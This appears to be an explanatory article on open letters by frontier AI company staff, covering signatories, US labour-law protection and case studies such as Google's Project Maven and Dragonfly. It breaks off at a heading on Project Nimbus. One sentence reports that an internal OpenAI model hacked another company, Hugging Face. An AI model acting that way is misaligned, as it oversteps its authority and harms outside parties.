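# Open letters by staff of frontier AI companies: who signs them, and whether employees or executives have more influence

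## What staff open letters are and how to judge their effect

An open letter is addressed to a particular person or body but published for everyone to read. Frontier AI companies are those that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and Google with its research arm Google DeepMind. Their employees have written open letters since 2018, when Google staff protested against Project Maven, a military contract. Later letters have dealt with safety, the freedom to speak about risks, who should control a company, and how fast AI development should go. Some carry only ordinary employees' names, some only executives' names, and some both. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls on the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) described the signatories as employees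 "including senior executives", and they ranged from software engineers to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Even when many people sign, it is hard to establish whether such letters change anything and, if they do, whose names matter most.

Unlike an open letter, an internal petition goes to the employer and stays inside the company, at least at first. The distinction is blurry in practice. For example, SpaceX fired eight engineers over a text that criticised its chief executive, Elon Musk. Eidelson and Grush called it an internal letter in *SpaceX workers who criticized CEO Elon Musk* (2024), but Josh Eidelson called it an open letter in Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

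A resignation statement usually comes from one person, who can no longer threaten to leave. When the safety researcher Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, he said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. A leak gives outsiders confidential information, which an open letter need not contain, and US labour lawyers treat the two differently. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes a March 2026 memorandum in which government lawyers concluded that an employee lost legal protection by posting a password-protected link to an internal meeting about sensitive business matters.

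Companies also sign letters in their own name. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led a statement in favour of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), signed by 235 companies, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can also endorse its employees' letter, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with *Pacing the Frontier* after it went live. Outside groups can organise a letter that staff sign. Notebookcheck reported that two outside non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised *Pacing the Frontier*.

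### Who counts as staff

Rank-and-file staff are employees without authority over company policy. They include senior researchers and engineers who hold no executive post, regardless of pay. Executives are chief executives, other C-level officers, chief scientists, vice presidents, and founders who still hold a leading post. Directors sit on the board, which oversees the company and can appoint or dismiss its chief executive. A person can be both an executive and a director.

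Chief scientists are the hardest of these to place, because the title sounds like a research job. US securities rules go by function. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of "executive officer"* (2012) covers a company's president, any vice president in charge of a principal unit or function, and anyone else who performs a "policy making function". A chief scientist who decides what an AI company trains next would seem to meet that test, but someone who only advises the chief executive might not. Williams Mullen's *Who Are Your Section 16 Officers* concludes from a court case about the head of a company's acquisitions programme that influential employees without the final say on major policy may fall outside the definition. Labour law has a lower threshold for management. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the majority held that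 effective recommendation or control is enough without final authority, since every corporation vests final authority in its board. So the head of a large research group could be management under labour law but not an officer under securities rules.

A signatory may also be a famous researcher with no stated post. A copy of the July 2026 list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives Leike's affiliation only as "Anthropic". On that evidence he belongs with the rank and file, although his name carries far more weight with other researchers than most others on the list. Many other signatories are "Member of Technical Staff", a title from which an outsider can learn little about seniority.

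Former employees should be counted separately because they cannot threaten to quit, their old employer cannot fire them, and they do not count toward the share of the workforce that signed. Some are now executives elsewhere. For example, Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as head of Safe Superintelligence.

### Where influence might come from

The usual argument for staff influence is that AI researchers are scarce. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if it doesn't agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI researchers had a good deal of this power. They could credibly threaten to leave because replacements were hard to find, the products needed constant upkeep, and anyone who left could expect a similar salary elsewhere. Specialists with little industry experience could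 earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield cites a small survey of British tech workers in which 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall.

He also acknowledged the limits. Most tech workers have no union, non-disclosure agreements restrict what they can say even after leaving, and a growing supply of graduates could erode the scarcity. A newer complication is that the companies' own models now do much of the programming. According to Willison, Anthropic's tool Claude Code writes 80% of the company's code. This could make individual engineers easier to replace, or it could make the few people who direct the models harder to replace, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

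Inside knowledge also gives staff influence, even if nobody quits. In the June 2024 Right to Warn letter, quoted by The Hill, 13 current and former employees described themselves as "among the few people" able to hold the companies accountable while government oversight was lacking.

Executives have the authority to decide what their companies do. If a chief executive signs a letter that asks AI companies to do something, one of those companies has already agreed. Executives also have easier access to ministers and legislators, and a government may take their signature as a sign that the industry will not fight a rule. The difference between staff and executives matters most when the letter is not addressed to the employer. Researchers who quit hurt their company but do not directly hurt a legislature, so staff who write to a legislature must rely on their expertise and on publicity. However,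 readers can suspect executives of a commercial motive. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that some critics dismissed the July 2026 effort as motivated by profit.

### What US labour law protects

Employees can lose their jobs for signing an open letter, and the law protects some signers more than others. The *National Labor Relations Act*, passed by the U.S. Congress in 1935, allows employees to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and bars employers from interfering with, restraining or coercing them for it. According to *Concerted Activity*, by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, workers may, for example, circulate a petition for better hours, or go together to the media or a government agency about problems at their workplace. They can lose this protection if they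 publicly disparage their employer's products without tying the complaint to a labour dispute.

The Act excludes supervisors, people who use independent judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline or direct others. Courts have also excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out company policy. Professionals are covered unless they fall into one of these groups. In *Yeshiva* the Supreme Court noted with approval that engineers who lead project teams still count as employees, even when they direct and evaluate the other members. Most research scientists on a list like that of July 2026 are probably covered, a research manager may not be, and a chief scientist almost certainly is not. Job titles do not determine who is covered, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act* points out.

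Legal protection depends on the subject of the protest as well as on whether the worker is a covered employee. Many letters by AI staff are about how a product will be used, and the position of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) on whether such protests are protected has changed with its leadership. In November 2019 Google fired Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, who had helped write a petition against supplying US Customs and Border Protection that about 1,500 colleagues signed. Google said that the three had broken its data-security rules. The NLRB left them out of a complaint it brought over other Google dismissals in December 2020, as NPR's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* (2020) reported. Their lawyer said that the agency's advisers had judged the activism unprotected, according to Gizmodo's *Biden's NLRB to Google*. President Biden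 then replaced the agency's general counsel, and in June 2021 the agency added all three to the case, as Engadget's *NLRB expands its Google complaint for alleged retaliatory dismissals* reported.

In July 2026, under another general counsel, the agency's lawyers took the narrower view. Microsoft had fired two employees who held a protest over Gaza on its campus after security staff repeatedly told them to move it. Their invitation linked indirectly to a months-old petition demanding that Microsoft end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government and protect employees' speech. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the lawyers concluded that the protest did not aim to improve working conditions and that the dismissals were lawful. They added that the Act does not cover efforts to steer a business's ultimate direction or "influence the product",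 even if they might also affect the company's finances and therefore employees' pay.

That reasoning reaches well beyond Microsoft. The lawyers did not have to decide whether Microsoft could punish employees for the petition itself, because it had not done so. Their advice does not bind the Board, but it indicates how the general counsel will act (Decker, *September 4, 2026*, 2026). A labour lawyer observes in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* that a Board under a different administration could decide otherwise. Existing precedent still protects a protest when working conditions are one real objective among several, but the general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn that precedent, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). On the general counsel's view, a letter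 against employees' confidentiality agreements has a fair claim to protection, while one that asks a company to drop a customer, or a government to prepare a slowdown, has a weak one. Separate whistleblower laws cover some disclosures.

The SpaceX engineers lost their case for a different reason. The NLRB dropped it in February 2026 after another agency concluded that SpaceX falls under the law for railways and airlines, which lacks equivalent protection for collective protest. The AI developer xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its staff may also lack that protection.

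### The yardstick

The same facts are worth collecting for every letter.

| Item | What to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Addressee | Whom the signatories ask to act: the employer, its board, a legislature, a regulator or a government |
| Demand | What they ask for, and whether the addressee has the power to do it |
| Number and rank | How many people had signed by a stated date, and how many were rank-and-file staff, executives or former employees |
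| Share of workforce | Signatories from one company divided by its number of employees at that date, with the source of the second number |
| Response | What the addressee did, including nothing |
| Announced concession | Any public promise or decision after the letter that meets part of the demand |
| Lasting change | Whether the concession is still in force two years later |

Even simple signature counts need careful interpretation. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures in the copy from its first day, 267 of them anonymous, and 1,324 by August 2. Organisers can check an anonymous signatory's employment and withhold only the name. Verified anonymous signatures are therefore good evidence of how many employees signed, but not of how senior they are, because the list shows the employer but not the job.

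The share of the workforce that signed is even less reliable. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided 350 signatories at OpenAI by 10,473, the number of employees on LinkedIn, to get 3.3%. Press reports in March 2026 had put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500, which would make the share 7.8%. For Google, he divided 199 signatories by the headcount of Google DeepMind alone, although the list includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The resulting 1.9% is too high for DeepMind and much too high for Google as a whole. The overall share of 4% also doesn't show who signed, and thezvi remarks that the share among the best-known researchers was far higher.

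A company's endorsement of a letter is different from a response by its addressee, though the two are easy to confuse. *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the US government, so the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, however welcome to the signatories, was not a response from the government. It is also too early to know whether a concession made in 2026 will last.

### Why cause is hard to establish

When a concession follows a letter, that is only weak evidence that the letter caused it, because other pressures nearly always act at the same time. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the public learned that an internal OpenAI model had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling advances. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the day after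 publication that he had discussed the need to slow down. If Washington builds the tools the signatories asked for, the hack, the advances and private conversations with executives could each have been a cause.

Executives may also sign letters that ask for what they already intend to do. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own research from the month before on AI systems that improve themselves, which it said pointed to the same need. Drafters make this more likely by choosing wording that senior people can accept. thezvi thought the text went about as far as it could without losing important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought it still played down the danger. If mild demands attract executives and addressees are also more likely to grant them, letters signed by executives will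 succeed more often even if their signatures have no effect.

A letter can also reveal opinion without changing it. After the letter came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, became more optimistic about how the world would handle the technology. Thezvi advised reading this as partly due to the letter's expected impact and partly due to learning that so many people had been willing to sign.

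In an invented example, a company called Norvane sells image-analysis software to a border agency under a contract that ends in December. In March, 300 rank-and-file staff, 15% of the workforce, publish a letter asking the chief executive not to renew the contract, and 40 of them say they will leave if she does. In June, she announces that Norvane will let it lapse.

Perhaps the sales team was already drafting the renewal in February, and the chance of withdrawal without a letter was 10%. The 40 included most of the people who maintained the product, and their threat raised the chance to 70%, an increase of 60 percentage points. Or perhaps the finance director had told the board in January that the contract lost money. Withdrawal was then already 90% likely, and the letter raised the chance to 95%, an increase of 5 points. An outsider would see the same letter and the same announcement in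 both cases.

Suppose the chief executive had also signed. If the finance director's paper had already decided the matter, the chief executive's signature would predict the withdrawal almost perfectly but contribute very little to it. The signature might still have an effect later, by making it embarrassing for Norvane to bid for the next contract.

Board papers from before March would be the best evidence for telling the two accounts apart, though outsiders seldom see them. A competitor with a similar contract and no staff letter offers a comparison. A concession that Norvane had no financial reason to make, such as a ban on all border work including the profitable kind, would also be evidence of the staff's influence if the company kept to it after newspapers stopped covering the story.

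## Google staff against Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in military video. The department set it up in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more footage than human analysts could watch. According to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, Maven was meant to detect objects in as many as 38 categories and track individuals as they came and went. Google worked on Maven from September 2017 until March 2019. Its employees' campaign against that work was the first big staff revolt at a frontier AI company, and people still cite it as evidence that staff letters can change what a company does.

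### The contract

Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran Maven day to day, had wanted Google's best researchers. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the programme, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Cukor got no reply from DeepMind and made no progress with Google Brain, another of the company's research groups. He ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers.

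Google kept its role in Maven quiet, working through an intermediary, ECS Federal, on terms that ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes September 2017 messages from Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team. She wrote that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million, and that she expected spending to rise to a budgeted $250 million a year. The Intercept read the $250 million as Google's own future revenue, but Black's wording is ambiguous and she may have meant the Pentagon's total spending on Maven. In that case, if Google had kept its initial 50% to 60% share, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year, still far more than the $10 million a year it started with.

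Black also linked Maven to a bigger contract, apparently the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing deal worth $10 billion over ten years. She added that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

Most Google employees outside the cloud business did not know about the contract until February 2018, five months after the company signed it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Then somebody posted about it on an internal mailing list, an argument broke out, and people inside the company talked to Gizmodo, which published the first press report in March.

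Google replied that it was supplying open-source tools for recognising objects in unclassified images, for "non-offensive uses only". This reply left out much of its involvement. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and Google continued to work with the military to improve the software, including its user interface. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons and that the contract was worth only $9 million.

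### The letter and the people behind it

The staff letter started as a petition inside Google and became an open letter on 4 April 2018, when The New York Times published it. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted the short letter, which is addressed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and opens with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked him to cancel Maven immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

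Much of their argument was about business. They wrote that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and make it harder to compete for talent. They argued that Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not make the work less risky for Google, which had the motto "don't be evil" and billions of users. Their moral argument was that Google could not hand responsibility for its technology to others. In answer to Greene's assurances, they predicted that the military, once it had the software, could easily use it to help fly drones and launch weapons. They did not threaten to resign.

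Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, counted more than 3,100 signatures on the day of publication. The count had reached nearly 4,000 by May. Firstpost gave the highest figure, more than 4,600 at the time of Google's decision on 1 June. Bloomberg News put 4,000 signatures at roughly 5% of full-time staff, which implies about 80,000 full-time staff, so 4,600 would be just under 6%.

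Dozens of the signatories were senior engineers, who had influence inside the company but would mostly count as rank and file. Nobody has reported that an executive signed. The signatories made up 5% or 6% of staff, and that share doesn't show what everyone else thought. According to Fortune (2021), Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that there were fewer protesters than military veterans and their family members at Google, and he could well be right.

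About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Firstpost later counted at least 13. Many gave their reasons in a document that circulated internally. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others had lost confidence in managers who, they felt, no longer listened. One realised they could not in good faith recommend Google to anyone, and so could not explain why they were still there. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011, left in April and complained of poor communication about the contract and about how the military was using Google's software.

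Academics outside Google backed the staff in a letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, which appeared on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They addressed it to four executives: Pichai, Greene, Larry Page of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. They asked for more than the staff had, including that Google promise not to let the military use the personal data it had collected and that it support an international ban on autonomous weapons.

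The academics who signed included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. More than 700 had signed by the day of Google's decision, according to The Intercept (2018), and 1,179 by 25 June, so up to two-fifths signed after Google had said it would leave. They could not withhold their labour from Google, but several taught computer science at Stanford, and a company worried about recruitment had reason to care what they thought.

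### Executives, and nine engineers

Greene had made government contracts central to her strategy for Google Cloud, and she defended Maven at a staff meeting shortly after the news broke. She later hosted debates with speakers for and against it. On 8 June, a week after announcing the end of the contract, she admitted in an internal email that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

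Emails from September 2017 revealed Li's part. She was a vice president as well as chief scientist, so she counts as an executive. When colleagues discussed how to present the contract, she told them to "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to The New York Times, as repeated by Business Insider. She correctly warned that journalists would treat the story as "red meat", and she wanted to protect the image of "Humanistic AI" that she and Greene had been promoting. Some people at Google criticised her because, in the published passages, she worries about publicity and doesn't object to the work itself. Black had argued for announcing the deal on Google's own terms, correctly predicting that the news would get out eventually.

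Eric Schmidt had an interest on the Pentagon's side. He had only recently stepped down as Alphabet's executive chairman, and he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group whose members had input on Maven.

A much smaller protest also reached the executives. Early in 2018 a group of influential engineers in the cloud business, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from others on a network. The feature would have been useful, and perhaps necessary, for Google to bid for sensitive military work. According to one of Bloomberg News' sources, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers' objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another source said only that the engineers had managed to reduce its scope. This account comes from current and former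 employees who would not name the nine, and it is unclear whether Google dropped the air gap or built it later. The feature was not technically very difficult, so Google could have found other people to build it.

### From the June decision to JEDI

On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division at its weekly meeting that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She also said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo's account from three people, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

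The signatories got less than they had asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it kept working until the contract ended in March 2019. It also did not commit to refusing other military contracts involving AI.

Google published the policy, its AI Principles, on 7 June. It pledged not to design or deploy AI in four areas: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The weapons exclusion also covered other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury. Google said it would keep working with the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

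The principles were much narrower than a ban on "warfare technology" and might have allowed Maven itself. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Maven's algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select the targets or order strikes. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of such software was to sort video, and that drone surveillance by a government at war broke no accepted norm. The principles did not mention contractors, as the staff letter had, and they named no one responsible for enforcement. Google also announced in them "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

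On 8 October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the contract were beyond its current government certifications. The lack of certifications alone might have been enough reason to withdraw. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional approval to handle government data at "moderate" security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

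Google added that it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. This suggests that Google had not ruled out military computing on principle. Pichai had also visited the Pentagon in late September to try to smooth relations, according to DatacenterDynamics, while Google also faced controversy over Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine in China.

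Staff pressure may still have contributed indirectly, even to the technical reason. The Group of Nine had delayed the air gap, a feature that would have helped with secret government work, and Google Cloud staff had said internally that Maven was speeding up the company's certification. But Google was already well behind its rivals before this, and finishing the air gap on schedule probably would not have let it catch up by October. Fortune overstated the employees' influence when it wrote in 2021 that thousands of them had "successfully lobbied to kill" the $10 billion plan. Their letter did not mention JEDI, and the Pentagon went ahead without Google.

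### Why Google gave up Maven

Greene blamed the backlash for the decision not to renew, and nothing else on record explains it as well. Nearly all the commercial reasons favoured renewal, including the expected growth, the faster certification and the connection with JEDI. At the June meeting Greene said Google had always described Maven as an 18-month contract, implying that it had simply ended on schedule, but the sales team's emails show that they expected it to grow. This case therefore has no equivalent of the finance director in the Norvane example.

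Amazon already had some computing work related to Maven, and Microsoft was also involved. Neither company faced a staff revolt over Maven on anything like the scale of Google's, and neither left the project. The comparison is rough, because Google depended more on the goodwill of ordinary users and had less military business to lose.

It is harder to say which part of the backlash changed Google's position. The signatures were not enough on their own, at least not quickly, since Google kept defending the contract after more than 3,100 employees had signed by early April. In May, with the total close to 4,000, Gizmodo reported that the pressure seemed to have done little to sway the company. Another 600 or so names can hardly have changed Pichai's mind. The new developments in the second half of May were the news of the resignations and then the leaked emails. The Intercept published its story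 about the emails on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement, but Google may have decided before that. Earlier the same week, it had told The New York Times that its forthcoming principles would rule out the use of AI in weaponry.

Thirteen of Google's 80,000 employees resigned, about one in 6,000, and there is no sign that Maven depended on them. If the resignations influenced Google, it was probably through news coverage or because executives feared that more would follow. That fear would fit Belfield's argument about the scarcity of AI specialists, and employees had warned about recruitment in their letter. But in the reported accounts, Greene talked about the backlash, not about losing engineers.

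The Group of Nine is the best evidence that a few people in the right jobs can do more than thousands of signatories. They got at least a partial concession from Hölzle by declining to write code for the air gap. But the air gap was not part of Maven, so their refusal could not have stopped the contract directly. Bloomberg's sources described the refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests. That is plausible, but people who took part in a movement, or sympathised with it, tend to remember its beginnings as important.

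Press coverage is probably the most important immediate cause, and the closest to what Greene herself said. But much of that coverage came from staff, so it partly reflects their influence. Employees told Gizmodo about the contract, their letter gave The New York Times a story, and somebody with access to internal email passed the sales team's messages to reporters. Those messages also exposed the gap between $9 million and $15 million, which made the executives' other assurances harder to believe. If employees hadn't been willing to talk, Google might have kept its name out of the news for the whole 18 months.

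Giving way also cost Google fairly little, because it lost only revenue it hoped to earn. JEDI, at an average of $1 billion a year, was worth at least four times as much as even the most generous forecast for Maven, and Google kept pursuing it for another four months. Greene may have thought that dropping Maven would calm the company before the bigger bid. Nobody has produced a document confirming this, but it would explain why Google gave up one contract and refused to promise anything about the next.

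### What became of the work and the pledge

According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026), Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work. Google also kept some ties to the project. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

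Cukor had hoped that Google would also build the screen where soldiers would see everything, which Manson describes as "a kind of Google Earth for war". After Google decided to leave, he went to Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military ties. Its prototype became the Maven Smart System, now used across the US armed forces. In 2022 the US Army used it to pass Ukraine the locations of Russian targets, up to 267 in a day. General Chris Donahue, who commanded that effort, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system. So the signatories correctly predicted where the software would lead, but Google's withdrawal did not prevent it.

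The protest may have delayed Maven. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, arguing that better AI on the cameras would have saved them. Kraus reports the claim without endorsing it. It would be very hard to test, since Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time and no one knows how fast they would have improved with Google's help.

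The pledge on weapons lasted six years and eight months. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found all four exclusions still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

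The new principles keep softer versions of two of the old exclusions. Google still says it will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and will weigh benefits against risks. The principles drop the specific promises about weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The new administration may have affected the timing, but the industry had been moving in this direction for years. Manson names the war in Ukraine as one turning point, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had also sought defence work. Google had sought another large Pentagon cloud contract in 2021, while the pledge was still in force.

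Both of Google's concessions count as lasting change on the two-year test. It stayed out of Maven, apart from the rented computing, and kept the weapons pledge for more than six years. It never accepted the wider demand for a permanent ban on warfare technology, so it was not reversing a concession when it signed a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in 2026 over the objections of hundreds of employees. Google may have kept some of its caution after the pledge ended, since it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

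Brown thought that the protest had caught Google's managers "flat-footed" in 2018 and that they were better prepared by 2021. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, described part of that preparation to Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. She said that Google shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that "It is harder to organize internally now." Employees had first learned about Maven on one of those lists.

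## Later staff letters at Google, 2018 to 2025

In August 2018, two months after Google gave up Maven, The Intercept revealed that the company was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees protested with a letter, as they had over Maven. Over the next six years they wrote more letters about the treatment of a colleague, a cloud contract with Israel and military use of DeepMind's technology. Later in 2018, Google made real concessions over Dragonfly and sexual harassment, but it made very few after that.

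### Dragonfly and the privacy team

Dragonfly, Google's planned search engine for China, would have blocked broad categories of information about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. Thousands of employees signed an internal letter in August saying the project raised "urgent moral and ethical issues", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns* (2018). Pichai responded publicly that the plans were at a very early stage, but that in tests the engine could serve more than 99% of Chinese queries.

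Google staff published an open letter on 27 November 2018 telling the company to drop Dragonfly, its project to build a censored search engine for China. They wrote that after "a year of disappointments" they no longer believed that Google put its values above its profits. Robertson (2018), in *Over 400 Google employees sign letter opposing censored Chinese search app*, counted 11 signatures at publication and 407 by the next afternoon. Morris (2018), in *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China*, noted that the early signatories included some senior software engineers. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the work was "exploratory" and that Google was not close to launching a search product in China.

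Outsiders also put pressure on Google. The Intercept reported protests in eight cities around the time of the letter. Two weeks later, about 50 human rights groups backed the staff in a letter of their own, which Hong Kong Free Press (2018) published.

Google's privacy staff did more direct damage to Dragonfly. They had clashed with the project's managers since 2017, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Yonatan Zunger, who had worked on the project and left Google in 2017, was the first insider to describe this on the record. He and three others told The Intercept that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, did not think Zunger's concerns were serious enough to change course. Beaumont and other executives then kept privacy and security staff out of key meetings and tried to sideline a review of possible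 human rights abuses.

Google's secrecy about Dragonfly backfired. *Google reportedly halts Chinese data collection program after ongoing pressure from employees* (Gallagher, 2018) explained that the project's engineers were using 265.com, a Beijing-based website, to help draw up the search engine's blacklists. Google stored Chinese users' searches from the site before sending them on to Baidu, a Chinese search company. The privacy team learned of this only from press reports, according to TechRadar's *Google's Project Dragonfly looks finished*, and complained. Google then shut down the data analysis system and reassigned several groups of engineers. In mid-December, The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reported that the project had effectively ended. Google had planned to launch the search engine between January and April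 2019 but did not.

Boing Boing's *Internal sources say googler uprising has killed Google's plans* (2018) quotes two people familiar with Dragonfly, who said that leaks and the backlash inside and outside the company had forced executives to shelve the launch, at least in the short term. By their account, the signatories share the credit with journalists, human rights groups and the members of Congress who questioned Pichai in December.

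The privacy team's contribution is easier to trace, because a source at Google called the 265.com data "integral to Dragonfly". The Next Web reported that this worried Kumi Naidoo of Amnesty International, because it suggested to him that Google had shelved the project over internal process rather than human rights. Like the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap, the privacy staff had influence because of their role in the work. But executives had worked around them for more than a year, and they could object to the data collection only after they learned about it from the press.

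### The November 2018 walkout

On 1 November 2018, more than 20,000 Google employees and contractors around the world walked out for about half an hour. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, a $90 million exit package after asking him to resign over an allegation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Seven employees organised the protest in less than three days.

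The best known of their five demands was an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends an employee's legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google dropped it for sexual harassment claims within about a week and for all employee claims in February 2019. The organisers also asked for a public report on harassment cases and an employee representative. Google offered an internal report and did not give them the representative.

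The turnout was equal to about a fifth of Google's full-time staff, though some of those who walked out were contractors. Less than 6% had signed the Maven letter. The size of the walkout, the press coverage and the possibility of a longer stoppage probably mattered more than the half hour of lost work, which cost Google very little. The main demand, an end to forced arbitration, was also cheap to meet, because no customer wanted forced arbitration and no revenue depended on it. As a protest about working conditions, the walkout also had firmer legal protection than the Maven letter.

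Two of the seven organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said that Google had retaliated by demoting or reassigning them, which the company denied. By July 2019, four of the seven had left.

### The letter for Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She set conditions for staying. In December, Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

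The group behind the walkout published a letter supporting her, which about 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders eventually signed. The signers asked the heads of Google's research division to explain how they had reached their decision about the paper, and to commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Jeff Dean, the executive in charge of AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of Google's standard for publication.

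Pichai apologised on 9 December for the doubts the episode had raised among staff and promised a review. Google later changed how it handled some departures, but did not publish the review or reinstate Gebru. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had taken confidential files out of the company. The letter had almost as many staff signatures as the Maven letter had when it was published. But its signatories were challenging a decision that senior managers had already carried out and publicly defended.

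### Project Nimbus

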